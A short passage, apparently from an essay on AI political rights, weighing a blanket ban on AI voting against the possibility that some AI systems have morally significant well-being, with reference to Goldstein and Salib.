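Until someone can reliably tell an independent AI voter from a manufactured one, excluding all AI systems from voting would be easier to enforce than any of these rules. But it would be unjust if some AI systems have well-being that matters morally. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether any do, and say the right voting rule depends partly on the answer.
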